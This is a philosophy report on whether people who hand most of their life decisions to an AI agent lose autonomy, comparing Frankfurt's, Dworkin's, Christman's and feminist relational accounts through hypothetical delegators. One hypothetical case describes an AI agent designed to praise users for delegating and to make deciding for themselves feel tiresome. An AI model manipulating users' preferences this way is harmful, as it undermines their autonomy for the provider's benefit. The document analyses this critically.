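# Do people who are content to let AI run their lives lose autonomy? Historical, relational and substantive accounts compared

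## Who is a contented delegator, and what is meant by autonomy?

Personal autonomy means governing one's life by one's own motives, values and decisions. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what it requires, and many of their examples involve one person deferring to another, such as a wife to her husband. AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out long tasks for a user with little supervision, raise the same question about deferring to a program. In this report, a contented delegator is someone who lets an AI system make most of the decisions in her life, is glad of it and wants it to continue. Philosophers of autonomy disagree about whether she has lost any autonomy, and much of the disagreement depends on facts that this definition leaves out.

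Ruth, a hypothetical bookkeeper, works on short contracts. Her AI agent reads the contracts on offer and accepts one. It sets her monthly budget, pays the bills and saves the rest. When her doctor offers two treatments for a bad knee, the agent picks one and books it. It also decides which invitations she accepts and whom she sees at weekends. It does all this about as well as Ruth would, and handles money and appointments rather better. Her sister once asked whether she would like to take back some of these decisions, and Ruth sincerely said no.

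Few people seem to want as much delegation as Ruth has. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July of that year about 45 tasks in nine areas of life, including travel, household management, money, medicine and emotional support. Each person saw one randomly chosen task per area and rated how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Of the 2,601 ratings, 15.0% were "the entire amount" and 16.0% were "none". Complete delegation was most popular for communication (25.3%) and travel (21.1%). For mental health and emotional support, 10.0% of ratings were "the entire amount" and 31.8% were "none".

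The respondents also described in writing how they would want the AI to work, and they often wanted it to do much of a task while they kept some involvement, oversight or final say. About 66% of the usable answers asked for help or collaboration, and 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself. Only 8.8% explicitly reserved review, approval or the last word, though someone who does not mention a veto may still expect to have one. The ratings concern single, mostly imagined tasks. Although 61.9% of the sample had a positive attitude towards AI, complete delegation was a minority choice in every area. Ruth has chosen something close to it in most areas at once, which makes her a limiting case. She is worth studying because whatever is fully true of her may be partly true of someone who has handed over only her finances.

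### Three things Ruth might have lost

People who feel uneasy about Ruth may worry about her well-being, her autonomy, or the value of having run her own life. One of these worries can be justified when the others are not.

Ruth seems to be doing well, but whether she has lost any well-being depends on what well-being is. *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (Darwall, 2006) describes two accounts. A utilitarian like Jeremy Bentham holds that only pleasant feeling is good in itself, so making one's own choices matters only as far as it leads to pleasure. On this view, Ruth has lost nothing if she is at least as happy as before. John Stuart Mill, as Darwall reads him, thought that personal autonomy is itself part of happiness, so a fall in Ruth's autonomy would count against her well-being even if every decision turned out well, though her savings and her mended knee might outweigh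 it.

Autonomy can also matter apart from welfare. One might think it good in itself that people direct their own lives, and Darwall argues that they also have a claim on one another to be allowed to do so. In his example, a middle-aged daughter visits her parents, who press her to eat her broccoli. Even if she would be better off eating it, they fail to respect her authority to make her own choices, and Darwall thinks this is the main thing wrong with paternalism. Ruth's case differs because, as her story stands, nobody has pressed anything on her and she welcomes what the agent does. So if she has lost autonomy, it is probably not because someone overrode her claim to it.

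Finally, there is the value of having run one's own life. A person can care about this without being any happier for it, just as she may want to have built her own house even if a builder would have made a better one. Michael Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* treats a self-authored life as a distinct good, one that a person can partly miss out on through an arrangement she chose autonomously. If he is right, Ruth could have lost something of value even if her decision to delegate was fully her own and her well-being rose.

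### What philosophers mean by autonomy

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* distinguishes personal autonomy from moral autonomy, which is Kant's idea of giving oneself the moral law, and from political autonomy, which is having one's decisions respected in a political setting. Only Ruth's personal autonomy is in doubt, since she may be as conscientious as anyone and she has her vote. Darwall defines personal autonomy as determining one's conduct by one's own most highly cherished values. This definition leaves unclear whether Ruth must do the determining herself. If she must, she may have little autonomy, but if it is enough that her values shape what happens, she may have a great deal, because the AI agent works from them.

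Ruth's decision to follow the agent does not settle whether she governs herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), anyone who acts has to treat her own judgement as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should do what someone else tells her. In this thin sense, a person who takes orders all day also governs herself. But she can have this formal authority over her actions while other forces determine what she does, just as a political leader can hold office without having any real power. A theory of autonomy has to say which forces these are. Philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction are examples, but agree very little about why. An agent that does what its user would want looks like neither, so these examples leave Ruth's case open.

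Local autonomy is autonomy in a particular choice or desire, and global autonomy is a lasting condition of a person's life. A man who enlists in the army after thinking it over makes a locally autonomous choice, but his global autonomy is lower for the next four years because other people decide where he lives and when he gets up. Conversely, a woman who generally runs her own life may give in one evening to a craving she would rather not have. The philosopher Marina Oshana uses "autonomy" to mean the global condition, in which a person has actual power and authority over the choices that matter to the direction of her life. The philosopher Diana Meyers distinguishes the ability to decide in particular situations from the ability to settle large questions, such as whether to become a mother or pursue a career. She thinks an upbringing can damage the ability to settle large questions and leave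 everyday decision-making intact, so that a person is autonomous to a degree. In Ruth's case, the distinction separates the question of whether her choice to delegate was autonomous from the question of whether the life she now leads is, since an autonomous choice can lead to a life that is not autonomous.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a person's autonomy depends on what she wants. On a procedural, or content-neutral, account, it depends on how she relates to her motives or came by them, whatever they are motives for. If a man entering a strict monastery has reflected on his wish to obey an abbot and stands by it, a procedural theorist will count the wish as his own, just as she would another man's wish to sail alone around the world. Part of the account's appeal is that it separates ruling oneself from ruling oneself well. People can autonomously want things that are foolish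 or bad for them, and outsiders cannot justify interfering by claiming that such wants are not really theirs.

Substantive accounts build values into the definition of autonomy. Strong versions restrict what a person can autonomously want, so a wish to be a slave, for instance, cannot be autonomous however carefully the person has thought about it. Weak versions instead require certain attitudes towards oneself, such as self-respect, and place no direct limit on what a person can want. A monk who obeys because he thinks himself worthless would then lack autonomy, but one who obeys out of devotion and still respects himself might have it.

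Accounts of autonomy also differ over the role of other people. Feminist philosophers coined the term "relational autonomy" partly in opposition to an older ideal of the autonomous person as self-sufficient and detached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* divides the resulting views into causal and constitutive ones. On a causal view, relationships help to produce autonomy or damage it. A girl whose parents ask what she thinks, and take the answer seriously, learns to make up her own mind and keeps that ability wherever she goes. On a constitutive view, certain social relations are part of what autonomy is. An enslaved man may reflect as clearly as anyone and still lack autonomy, because someone else holds power over his life. He would gain autonomy by being freed, even if nothing in his mind changed. Garnett, in *The Autonomous Life*, defends an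 especially simple constitutive view, on which a person is autonomous just to the extent that others would find it difficult to subject her to their wills.

The procedural/substantive division is distinct from the causal/constitutive one. Procedural accounts are usually causal, but Andrea Westlund defends one that is constitutive. It puts no limit on what a person may want, but it makes a relation to other people part of the definition of autonomy. If relationships matter only as causes, then to judge Ruth's autonomy it is enough to ask how living with the agent has affected her abilities and attitudes. If they are part of autonomy itself, one also has to ask who controls the agent and what that person could do to her.

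### The Deferential Wife

Much of the debate about contented deference grew from an imagined character, the Deferential Wife, whom Thomas Hill (1991) describes in *Servility and self-respect*, first published in 1973. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. She moves to a new city for his job and counts her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She does not defer in some matters so that he will defer in others. She seldom develops values or interests apart from her husband's, and ranks any that she has below his. She is happy, though she does not defer in order to be happy, and she is proud to serve him.

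Hill was writing about servility, not autonomy. He was puzzled by how anything could be wrong with a servile person's conduct if she sacrifices only her own interests. According to Stark's *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself* (1997), his answer is that a person who fails to value her moral rights properly violates a duty to herself. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill later described the fault as a failure to appreciate one's equal basic rights, either because one does not know one has them or because one cares too little about the status they give.

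Philosophers of autonomy adopted the character because she is awkward for them. Many people feel that she is not running her own life, but it is hard to say what she lacks. Westlund points out that the wife seems entirely unambivalent about her role. On Harry Frankfurt's influential view, a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it, and the wife appears to pass that test. Susan Babbitt had concluded the opposite, arguing that habitual servility defines this woman's sense of self and that the concept of autonomy does not apply to such a self. Oshana instead asks how much actual power such a woman has over her life, and Garnett asks whether her deference amounts to being ruled by another person.

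Garnett assumes that the wife is not afraid of violence or a ruinous divorce, and that she is not making the best of a bad set of options. These assumptions separate her own psychology from what other people would do to her if she stopped deferring. He grants that they are unrealistic, since many and probably most women who commit to unequal relationships do so because social norms have left them nothing better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009) likewise links the wife's desires to a world in which women lack access to education and good jobs and so depend on men for money.

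*Deep Deference, Autonomy, and The Deferential Wife*, a dissertation from the University of California, Riverside, compares the deferential wife with a second woman who has committed herself to the same deference, but who we know made the commitment autonomously. It concludes that the original wife is not autonomous, and that anyone who cares about autonomy should still be concerned about the second woman's choice. The comparison is helpful for thinking about AI because it separates how someone came to live deferentially from what that life is like once it has begun.

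Like the Deferential Wife, Ruth is glad of the arrangement, is under no threat, and defers across most of her life, not only where she lacks expertise. After enough years, she might also stop forming preferences about matters that the agent always settles.

But the differences are large. The wife puts another person's wishes in place of her own, whereas Ruth's agent has no preferences of its own about what she wears. If it works as described, it serves her interests, although the company that runs it has interests of its own. The wife's deference also belongs to a system in which women serve men. There may be no such system behind Ruth, who can be well educated and comfortably off. And nothing suggests that the husband knows better than his wife which city would suit her, while Ruth's agent may make better decisions than she does. Someone who thinks the wife lacks autonomy therefore need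 not say the same of Ruth. It depends on which feature of the wife's situation makes her lack autonomy, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Six delegators

Ruth's story leaves out how she came to delegate, what she thinks of her own judgement, and whether she could stop. Six fuller versions of her supply these details. In each, the agent decides about as well as its user would or better, and the user is glad and wants to continue. The reviewer is the baseline, and each of the other five differs from her in one main respect. Real people would combine several of these features. Separating them is artificial, like Garnett's assumptions about the wife, and serves the same purpose of making clear which fact is responsible when a philosopher's view gives different answers for two of the six. Most of the accounts concern deference between people, so they have to be extended somewhat to apply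 to any of these cases.

The reviewer thought about delegating for several weeks, compared it with carrying on as she was, and chose to delegate. She reads the agent's summaries and sometimes reverses a decision. She has kept the skills to draw up a budget or compare two treatments herself. She sets the agent's aims and could switch it off now with little difficulty.

The drifter never made that choice. She began with a calendar assistant. An update turned on automatic purchases, a renewal added medical bookings, and each time she kept the default setting. She has the same skills as the reviewer, sees the same summaries and could stop just as easily. She has never asked herself whether she wants to live like this, though she would not object if someone asked her.

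The steered user differs in where her liking came from. Her provider wanted to keep her as a customer, so it designed the agent to praise her whenever she handed something over and to make deciding for herself feel tiresome. Like the reviewer, she reflected before committing herself, but she did so with a fondness that the company had cultivated. The case has two versions. In version A, she would object if she learned how the provider had done this, and would no longer regard the liking as her own. In version B, if she learned the same facts, she would think them over and go on as before without resentment.

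The self-doubter thinks that her own judgement deserves no weight in her own life, even on questions that involve no expertise, such as which of her friends she would like to see. This goes further than believing that the agent is better at tax returns, which the reviewer may also believe and which may well be true. Of the six, she is the closest to Hill's wife, except that she has no husband whose wishes take the place of her own.

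The norm-follower respects herself, considers her judgement as good as her neighbours', and expects other people to listen when she speaks. But people where she lives think that deciding important things for oneself is irresponsible, like driving without a seat belt, and she accepts this norm. Nobody forces her to delegate, but she does so because she thinks a responsible adult would.

The locked-in user has the same mind and history as the reviewer, including the same weeks of thought, skills and habit of reading summaries, but her surroundings differ. Since she signed up, her bank, employer and clinic have all stopped dealing with anyone except through an agent, so she can no longer leave. Her provider can also change the agent's goals without asking her, though so far it has not. Her days go just as the reviewer's do, and she would choose to stay if she could leave.

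## Is it enough that the delegator wants to delegate?

Ruth wants her AI agent to go on making her decisions, so she is living as she wants to live. That may not be enough for her to govern herself, because people can want things in ways that do not seem to be their own doing, as a reluctant addict wants a drug. Harry Frankfurt tried to explain how such wants differ from others. He was writing about free will and what makes someone a person, not about delegating to AI, but much later work on personal autonomy starts from his account.

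### Higher-order desires and the regress

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as take a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving so that he knows what it is like, without wanting to give in to it. A person who wants a certain desire to be the one that moves her to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

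Frankfurt describes three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. When he does, he can truly say that a force other than his own made him take the drug. The wanton addict also has cravings, but does not care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is glad to be addicted, and if his craving faded, he would do whatever he could to get it back, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*. Frankfurt thinks that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will. He also thinks that this addict's will is not free, because the craving would make him take the drug whatever he thought of it.

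Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, finds two ideas of freedom mixed together in this case. On the first, a person is free only if she could have made a different desire her will. On the second, she is free if she is moved by the desire she wants to be moved by, whether or not she could have made another her will. Rostbøll argues that Frankfurt's later papers keep only the second idea, which more readily counts Ruth as free. If she wants to let the agent decide, and wants that wish to guide her, it does not matter that years of habit may have made the wish hard to give up.

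Gary Watson raised the best-known objection to Frankfurt's account in 1975. A second-order desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should count as what the person herself really wants. Someone might have several conflicting second-order desires and not care which of them prevailed, which would make her a wanton with respect to those desires. If each desire must be endorsed by a higher one, the series never ends, and if it stops somewhere, Frankfurt has to explain why it stops there.

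According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marilyn Friedman thought it begged the question to place a "true self" at the top of a hierarchy of desires, and proposed that desires of different orders should be integrated with one another. Suppose that Ruth approves of delegating but snaps at the agent whenever it turns down a party invitation. A strict hierarchy ranks her approval above her irritation, but on an integrated view, the irritation may be a reason to doubt that the approval represents her.

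Frankfurt answered Watson in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) with an analogy from arithmetic. A woman adds up a column of figures, checks the total and accepts it without reservation. She could go on checking forever, but stopping is not arbitrary, because she expects every further accurate check to give the same answer. Similarly, a person can stop asking whether she wants to want something once she has no conflict or doubt left about it. Frankfurt calls her commitment wholehearted. She may still be wrong, as anyone who stops deliberating may be.

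Some critics thought this asked too much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Edwina Barvosa-Carter, who sees ambivalence as inescapable for many people who inherit conflicting values and traditions. It would be odd to say that these people cannot govern themselves. Michael Bratman later made a different objection, that a person can reach a decision and still not identify with it. If so, deciding cannot be what makes a desire her own.

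By then Frankfurt had stopped relying on decisions. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he held that a person must be satisfied with her higher-order endorsement, and that being satisfied is "simply having no interest in making changes". *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters 2016) quotes the passage meant to end the regress. The satisfied person does not need to believe that her condition is satisfactory, approve of it, intend to keep it or do anything else. Since satisfaction is not a further attitude, it needs no higher attitude to back it up. She might even know that she could improve her condition without losing anything, and not care.

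### Does unreflective contentment count?

The drifter seems to fit this description. She never chose how she lives, but she has no interest in changing it. She therefore counts as satisfied if satisfaction requires nothing of a person.

The 1992 paper contains a further condition, however, and she does not meet it. Frankfurt writes that the absence of any wish for change must be reflective. It has to come from the person's understanding and evaluation of how things are with her, and it must not be "wantonly unselfconscious". The drifter has never evaluated how things are with her. She kept one default setting and then another. She would not object to the arrangement if someone asked her, but Frankfurt's test concerns the attitudes she has, not the ones she would form. (Theorists of autonomy disagree about this in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some think it enough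 for a person to relate to her motives in the right way under specified circumstances.)

The drifter also lacks the higher-order endorsement that satisfaction presupposes. Frankfurt introduced satisfaction as an addition to such an endorsement. She is glad to have the AI agent and wants to keep it, but she has no attitude to her own readiness to hand things over.

Rostbøll doubts Frankfurt's claim that a person's satisfaction can come from evaluating her condition even though it doesn't require her to think or do anything. Evaluating one's condition seems to involve comparing it with something else and taking a stance, and then one can ask what backs the stance. But if she takes no stance, she closely resembles the wanton. This objection seems right, and it makes the drifter's case less secure than the text alone suggests. If reflection is required, the drifter fails the test, but the requirement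 brings back the regress. Dropping it lets her pass, along with everyone else who has never thought about the matter.

Frankfurt later required less reflection, but still some. His 2004 lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2005), describe identifying with the contents of one's own mind as "the default condition", which comes about so easily that people rarely notice it. People can accept their motives with approval or "in weary resignation". They can respond to themselves in passing, without much thought or full awareness. But they must respond in some way, which requires them to interrupt their immersion in what they are doing, look at what is going on in them, and settle what they think or how they feel about it.

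Suppose the drifter notices, while the agent is booking her dentist, how readily she leaves such things to it. She feels comfortable about that and gives it no more thought. This would probably be enough for Frankfurt's account in the lectures, but it is doubtful that it amounts to the evaluation he asked for in 1992. Most people who drift into relying on an AI system have presumably had a moment like this. The drifter as originally described has not, so she doesn't meet either version of Frankfurt's condition.

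Someone can be a wanton about one desire and not about others. The drifter is a wanton about delegating, but she may care a great deal about whether ambition or kindness guides her at work. Frankfurt holds that the question of free will does not arise for a wanton. On this view, the drifter is not delegating against her will, as the unwilling addict takes the drug against his, because she has not yet formed a will about delegating.

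### The other delegators and the hypnotist

The reviewer passes at every stage. She thought for weeks, reached a decision without reservation and has no wish to undo it.

The norm-follower also passes, as long as she accepts the norm wholeheartedly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accounts like Frankfurt's treat the origin and content of a person's higher-order attitudes as irrelevant, and do not require those attitudes to be especially rational or well informed. So it does not matter that her neighbours taught her the norm, or that the norm requires her not to decide things for herself.

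The self-doubter probably passes, but the reason she passes may cast doubt on the test. She wants the agent to decide because she thinks her own judgement deserves no weight, and she has no inclination to change this. Peeters reports David Velleman's point that someone can lack any inclination to change because she is depressed or bored. Frankfurt's requirement of reflection does not obviously exclude this, since a depressed person can evaluate her condition and conclude that trying to change it is pointless. He also does not equate satisfaction with happiness. In the lectures, he compares satisfaction to what Spinoza called acquiescence to oneself, and says that it can go along with terrible suffering. If the self-doubter has given up on herself, Frankfurt has no clear way to count that against her.

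The locked-in user also passes. She cannot stop using an agent, but this limits what she can do, not which desires she can have or endorse. Frankfurt argued in 1969 that someone who has no alternative to an action may still do it for some other reason. The locked-in user stays because she likes the arrangement, and she liked it before her bank and clinic left her no way to stop. A neighbour might have disliked AI agents until the bank required one, and then grown fond of hers. Rostbøll objects that Frankfurt's account cannot distinguish such cases. If each woman now has the desires she wants to have, both pass, even though the neighbour may only have adjusted to what she could not avoid.

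That leaves the steered user, whose provider cultivated her liking for delegation. She passes in both versions of the case. In version A, she would disown the liking if she learned how the company had produced it, and Frankfurt would then regard it as external to her. She has not learned this, so her delegating is her own. It would stop being her own if she read about the company's methods in a newspaper, even though the history of the desire would be the same.

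Critics make this point with a more extreme case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypnotist who interferes with a person's second-order desires. A thorough hypnotist could install in her a first-order desire to delegate, a volition in favour of that desire, and complete satisfaction with both. She would then pass Frankfurt's test as the reviewer does, but most people would hesitate to say that she governs herself.

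Frankfurt replied that the cause of a desire does not matter, only whether the person identifies with it. In the lectures, he argues that people become responsible for their characters by taking responsibility for them, whereas Aristotle thought they were responsible because they helped to produce them. For Frankfurt, what counts is a person's present effort to manage herself, not how she came to be that way. Nobody designs her life from scratch, and if causes outside a person's control, or even chance, give her a will without internal conflict, he sees no reason to call that will unfree.

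The argument does show that a desire can be one's own even if one did not create it. Ruth's liking for order may have come from a tidy mother, and it is no less hers for that. But the argument does not show that all outside causes are equally harmless. The causes that Frankfurt mentions in the lectures are "indifferent to our interests and wishes", whereas the hypnotist and the steered user's provider both intend her to have particular desires. In *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975), Frankfurt distinguished a deliberate manipulator who controls a person from moment to moment, like a puppet, from one who gives her a stable character and then leaves her alone. He thought that the person with the new character could be responsible for what she went on to do. The steered user's provider falls between the two, since its agent goes on praising her each time she hands something over.

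Richard Double, whose criticism Rostbøll adopts, thinks that decisive identification shows at most that people feel free, since even a grossly irrational person can be decisive. Double also asks whether a person has true beliefs about her own mind, the motivation and skill to examine her desires critically, and the power to change them as a result. The reviewer seems to meet these conditions, but the steered user may not, since she probably believes that she likes delegating because it works well, and does not know how much she likes the praise. A problem with adding such conditions is that many ordinary choices will fail them as well, because people are often wrong about such things as why they like their jobs.

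### Choosing to do as another says

Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar hierarchy of desires in the 1970s, agreed with the critics about the hypnotist. He held that an autonomous person identifies with her motives and does so with what he called procedural independence. She lacks this independence if someone has made her identify with them through hypnosis, manipulation, subliminal influence or other means that subvert her ability to reflect.

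The steered user is harder to classify than the hypnotist's victim. Her provider deliberately made deciding feel tiresome, which looks like manipulation, but she did reflect, and friends and advertisers also use praise to influence people. Dworkin acknowledged that his condition requires a way to distinguish influences that subvert reflection from those that improve it. John Christman later proposed asking whether the person would reject the desire if she learned how it came about, a test that gives different answers for versions A and B. Dworkin's condition should give the same answer for both, because it concerns the influence itself and the provider did the same thing in each.

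Dworkin denied that autonomy also requires substantive independence, which for him meant, roughly, keeping one's decisions in one's own hands. (Marina Oshana uses the same phrase for real power over the main matters of one's life, and thinks that autonomy does require it.) On Dworkin's view, a person who wants to live under the discipline of a monastery or an army is not less autonomous for that reason alone. When Odysseus orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas for release, they carry out his will by obeying the earlier order. Dworkin even accepted that someone could autonomously choose to be a slave. His main argument was that requiring substantive independence would make autonomy incompatible with loyalty, commitment and love, since people who are loyal, committed or in love let something other than their independent judgement determine much of what they do.

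This is probably the most direct defence of Ruth in the literature. If a person can autonomously put herself under an abbot, she can put herself under an AI agent. Dworkin's later work is also more favourable to the drifter than Frankfurt's. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he described autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. The drifter has this capacity, even though she has not used it on her delegating. But Dworkin also thought that an autonomous person needs some ability to make her preferences effective, and the locked-in user has lost some of that. She can still reflect on whether to leave, but she could not act on a decision to do so.

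### Wanting the arrangement and wanting the decisions

Ruth differs from the monk in a way that matters for both Frankfurt and Dworkin. When the abbot tells the monk to dig the garden, the monk hears the order and picks up a spade. He may not have wanted to dig, but he does want to obey this order, and he could notice if he didn't. Ruth's agent carries out its own decisions, and often she has no desire about the particular matter because she does not know it has come up.

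Suppose that Ruth has an old friend, Dana. Ruth gave the agent charge of her invitations partly because she cares about keeping up with her friends and is bad at answering messages. She has also told it that she sleeps badly after late evenings. Dana's evenings always run late, so between January and June the agent declines nine of her invitations and accepts other people's invitations to evenings that end earlier. Ruth sleeps well and has a pleasant spring. In July she meets Dana and finds out about the declined invitations. She says, sincerely, that she would never have chosen to drop Dana, and also that she still wants the agent to handle her invitations.

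Ruth endorses the policy and rejects one of its results, which is consistent. But it is unclear what Frankfurt's test implies about the spring. The test applies to desires that move a person to act, and the only such desire here was her wish to let the agent handle her invitations, which she held wholeheartedly. She had no desire to see less of Dana, so she had nothing to identify with or disown, and the test doesn't apply to her not seeing Dana.

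A defender of Ruth could say that her endorsement of the policy extends to the decisions made under it. She knew that the agent would sometimes get things wrong, and she accepted this so that she wouldn't have to think about invitations. People accept a similar risk when they hire an accountant. Nobody thinks that a client has lost control of her life because she hasn't endorsed each entry on her tax return, and a theory that required this would imply that almost no one is autonomous.

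But Ruth's endorsement carries over only so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how ignorance can undermine a person's authority over what she does. If she authorises herself to do one thing because she thinks it avoids another, and it in fact amounts to doing that other thing, there is a sense in which she has not authorised what she is doing. Ruth delegated her invitations partly to avoid neglecting her friends, but by delegating them she neglected Dana. Her endorsement covers the agent's mistakes about restaurants more convincingly than it covers her neglect of Dana.

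It may also matter how much Ruth cares about the subject. In the lectures, Frankfurt distinguishes wanting something from caring about it. A man may idly want to flick away a crumb, and would not mind if he stopped wanting to. If he cares about something, he wants to go on wanting it, and he takes steps to refresh the desire if it starts to fade. Ruth's electricity tariff is like the crumb, so the agent can change it without taking over anything she cares about. But if she cares about her friend Dana, then on Frankfurt's description she has to do some work to keep that concern alive, and answering the invitations used to be part of that work. She could wholeheartedly endorse the policy for years while the concern faded, without ever deciding to let it go.

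The reviewer has some protection against this because she reads summaries and sometimes reverses decisions. She would probably have caught the third or fourth refusal, at least if the summary gave names rather than just reporting that the agent had declined some late events. Frankfurt and Dworkin do not require this kind of checking, so on their views a delegator who never reads a summary can be as autonomous in delegating as the reviewer is. That leaves open how many of the resulting decisions are the delegator's own, and in Ruth's case those decisions cover most of what happens in her life.

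### Friedman's threshold

Friedman's later work allows that Ruth's choice could be autonomous, but less so than some other choices. In *Autonomy, Gender, Politics* (2003), she defends a content-neutral account, on which a person can autonomously choose a subservient life if she has reflected on her wants and reaffirmed them under suitable conditions. But Friedman also thinks that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a choice that affirms the value of autonomy is more autonomous than one that passes this threshold but gives autonomy up.

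Friedman's account separates some of the six people whom Frankfurt would treat alike. The reviewer delegates, but she keeps her skills, sets the agent's aims and overrules it when she disagrees, so the way she delegates affirms her autonomy to some extent. The norm-follower may have reflected just as carefully, but her choice would rank lower, even if it still counts as autonomous, because she accepts a norm against deciding important things for oneself. Friedman does not reach either verdict herself, as her examples concern people who defer to other people.

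One might object that an account which gives extra credit for valuing autonomy is no longer neutral about what people want. Friedman can reply that it is still neutral about whose choices deserve respect, which matters most. If passing the threshold is what entitles a person to respect for her choice, then outsiders have no more right to override the norm-follower than the reviewer. The extra degrees would matter to someone deciding how to live or how to bring up a child. It is still not obvious why affirming autonomy should make a choice more autonomous, rather than make more autonomy likely later. A man who wholeheartedly joins a strict monastery has arguably governed himself in that choice as fully as one who wholeheartedly decides to stay out.

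Friedman also allows that a person may reasonably rank her own future autonomy below other goods, and might give some of it up for her faith or for a marriage she values more than having her own way. Ruth could similarly think she has made a good exchange if the agent frees four evenings a week for her and she spends them with her ill father, even if she knows that she will decide less for herself from now on.

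## Does it matter how the delegator came to be content?

Frankfurt's test gives the reviewer and the steered user the same result because it ignores where their desires came from. John Christman has argued since the early 1990s that the origin of a desire matters. On his view, a person's contentment is her own only if she would still be content after learning how she came to be so. He developed the theory to explain whose values deserve weight in moral and political argument, so the conclusions below about people who delegate to AI are applications of his theory, not claims he has made.

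### Resisting a desire

*The concept of autonomy* (Jennings, 1996) describes Christman's opening example, a woman who comes back from a religious cult mindlessly repeating its creed, with few signs of the person she used to be. Like the hypnotist's victim, she may pass Frankfurt's test. Christman thinks we are bothered by how she acquired her beliefs, because she took so little part in the process. The irrationality of those beliefs may not explain why she lacks autonomy, since plenty of people hold strange religious beliefs without seeming to have lost control of their lives.

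Friedman's proposal that a person's desires should be integrated would not exclude the convert either. Christman replies in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that brainwashers could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires, and that she might go on building her whole life around their directives.

In the same paper, he proposed that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets these conditions:

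- She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
- Her lack of resistance, actual or hypothetical, does not come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
- Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Minimal rationality is a weak requirement. Jennings explains that the person must not act on contradictions or mistaken inferences that she could easily bring to mind, but she does not need good evidence for her beliefs. Ruth fails if she believes that her agent never overspends and also remembers that it overspent in March, but she passes if she just trusts it on thin evidence. Christman kept the requirement weak because he thought that governing oneself should not amount to being clever. He also wanted a fixed threshold for normal autonomy. Jennings objects that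 autonomy comes in degrees, since nobody would stop psychotherapy just because the patient had reached the threshold.

The conditions are also meant to stop the regress that troubled Frankfurt. Christman holds that a person's approval of how her desire developed needs no further approval, as long as she is self-aware enough and minimally rational when she gives it. The cult member may well approve of how the leader won her over, but her approval does not meet these conditions.

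### From resistance to alienation

Christman soon revised this account in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to the philosopher Alfred Mele, extending it from desires to values, character traits and other states of mind. He also admitted a difficulty with the 1991 conditions. He might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods his teacher used. If he would have resisted the lessons, the conditions imply that his love of playing is not his own, which seems wrong.

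Christman avoids this result in his later work, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*. He holds that autonomy depends on how a person would regard a trait if she knew its history, not on what she thinks of the history. Someone can believe that her parents were too strict and still accept how she turned out. He contrasts this with a revolutionary who stays devoted to her cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, though she has suppressed the memory. If she would disavow her devotion once she remembered the torture, her autonomy is in question.

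Christman gave the theory its fullest form in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), and *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes his conditions, which apply to a person's "basic organizing values and commitments". She must be competent to form intentions based on the value and act on them, with the social, bodily, emotional and intellectual abilities this takes. She must be generally able to reflect critically on the value and on her other basic motives. If she did reflect on the value at length, under various conditions and in light of how she acquired it, she would not be alienated from it. Finally, nothing would distort that imagined reflection. Christman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient for autonomy with respect to the value.

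Rodríguez Apólito (2020) adds in *Limiting Heteronomy* that the person must reach similar conclusions when she repeats her reflection in different contexts, so a conclusion she reaches only when furious does not count. Her picture of her own past only has to fit the accepted evidence, since nobody has a complete account of how they became who they are.

To be alienated from a trait, in Christman's sense, is both to judge and to feel that one cannot accept it. The person judges that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. She also feels constricted by it, as though by an outside force, and wants to reject it and resist its effects. A man who coolly concludes that his love of gossip is unworthy, and goes on enjoying it, is not alienated from it. Nor is Ruth when she feels irritated with her agent one morning and thinks no more about it. (In later work, according to Rodríguez Apólito,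 Christman suggested that the feeling may be evidence enough of the judgement.)

Christman prefers this test to endorsement because he thinks neither sense of "identifying" with a trait is suitable. Admitting that one has the trait is too weak a condition, since an addict can admit to his craving. Wholehearted approval is too strong, because only very lucky people approve of everything that moves them. Ruth may think that a better person would answer her own messages, yet leave hers to the agent without being troubled by it. She does not wholeheartedly endorse her reluctance to answer them, but it would be odd to call it an alien force.

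### The drifter

The drifter paid no attention to how her wish to delegate developed, so whether she meets the 1991 conditions depends on what she would have done if she had. She probably would have done nothing. She kept the setting when the update turned on automatic purchases, and there is no reason to think a closer look would have changed her mind. We are already supposing that she thinks about the default, so it doesn't matter here that defaults work partly because people don't think about them. She is also not deceiving or contradicting herself, so she meets the conditions.

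She also passes the 2009 version. She has the reviewer's skills and can reflect on her life as well as anyone. If she looked back on several different days at how she had handed over her calendar, then her purchases, then her medical bookings, she might be surprised at how far it had gone, but she would not object. Frankfurt's account excluded her because she has never evaluated her situation, but Christman only asks how an evaluation would turn out.

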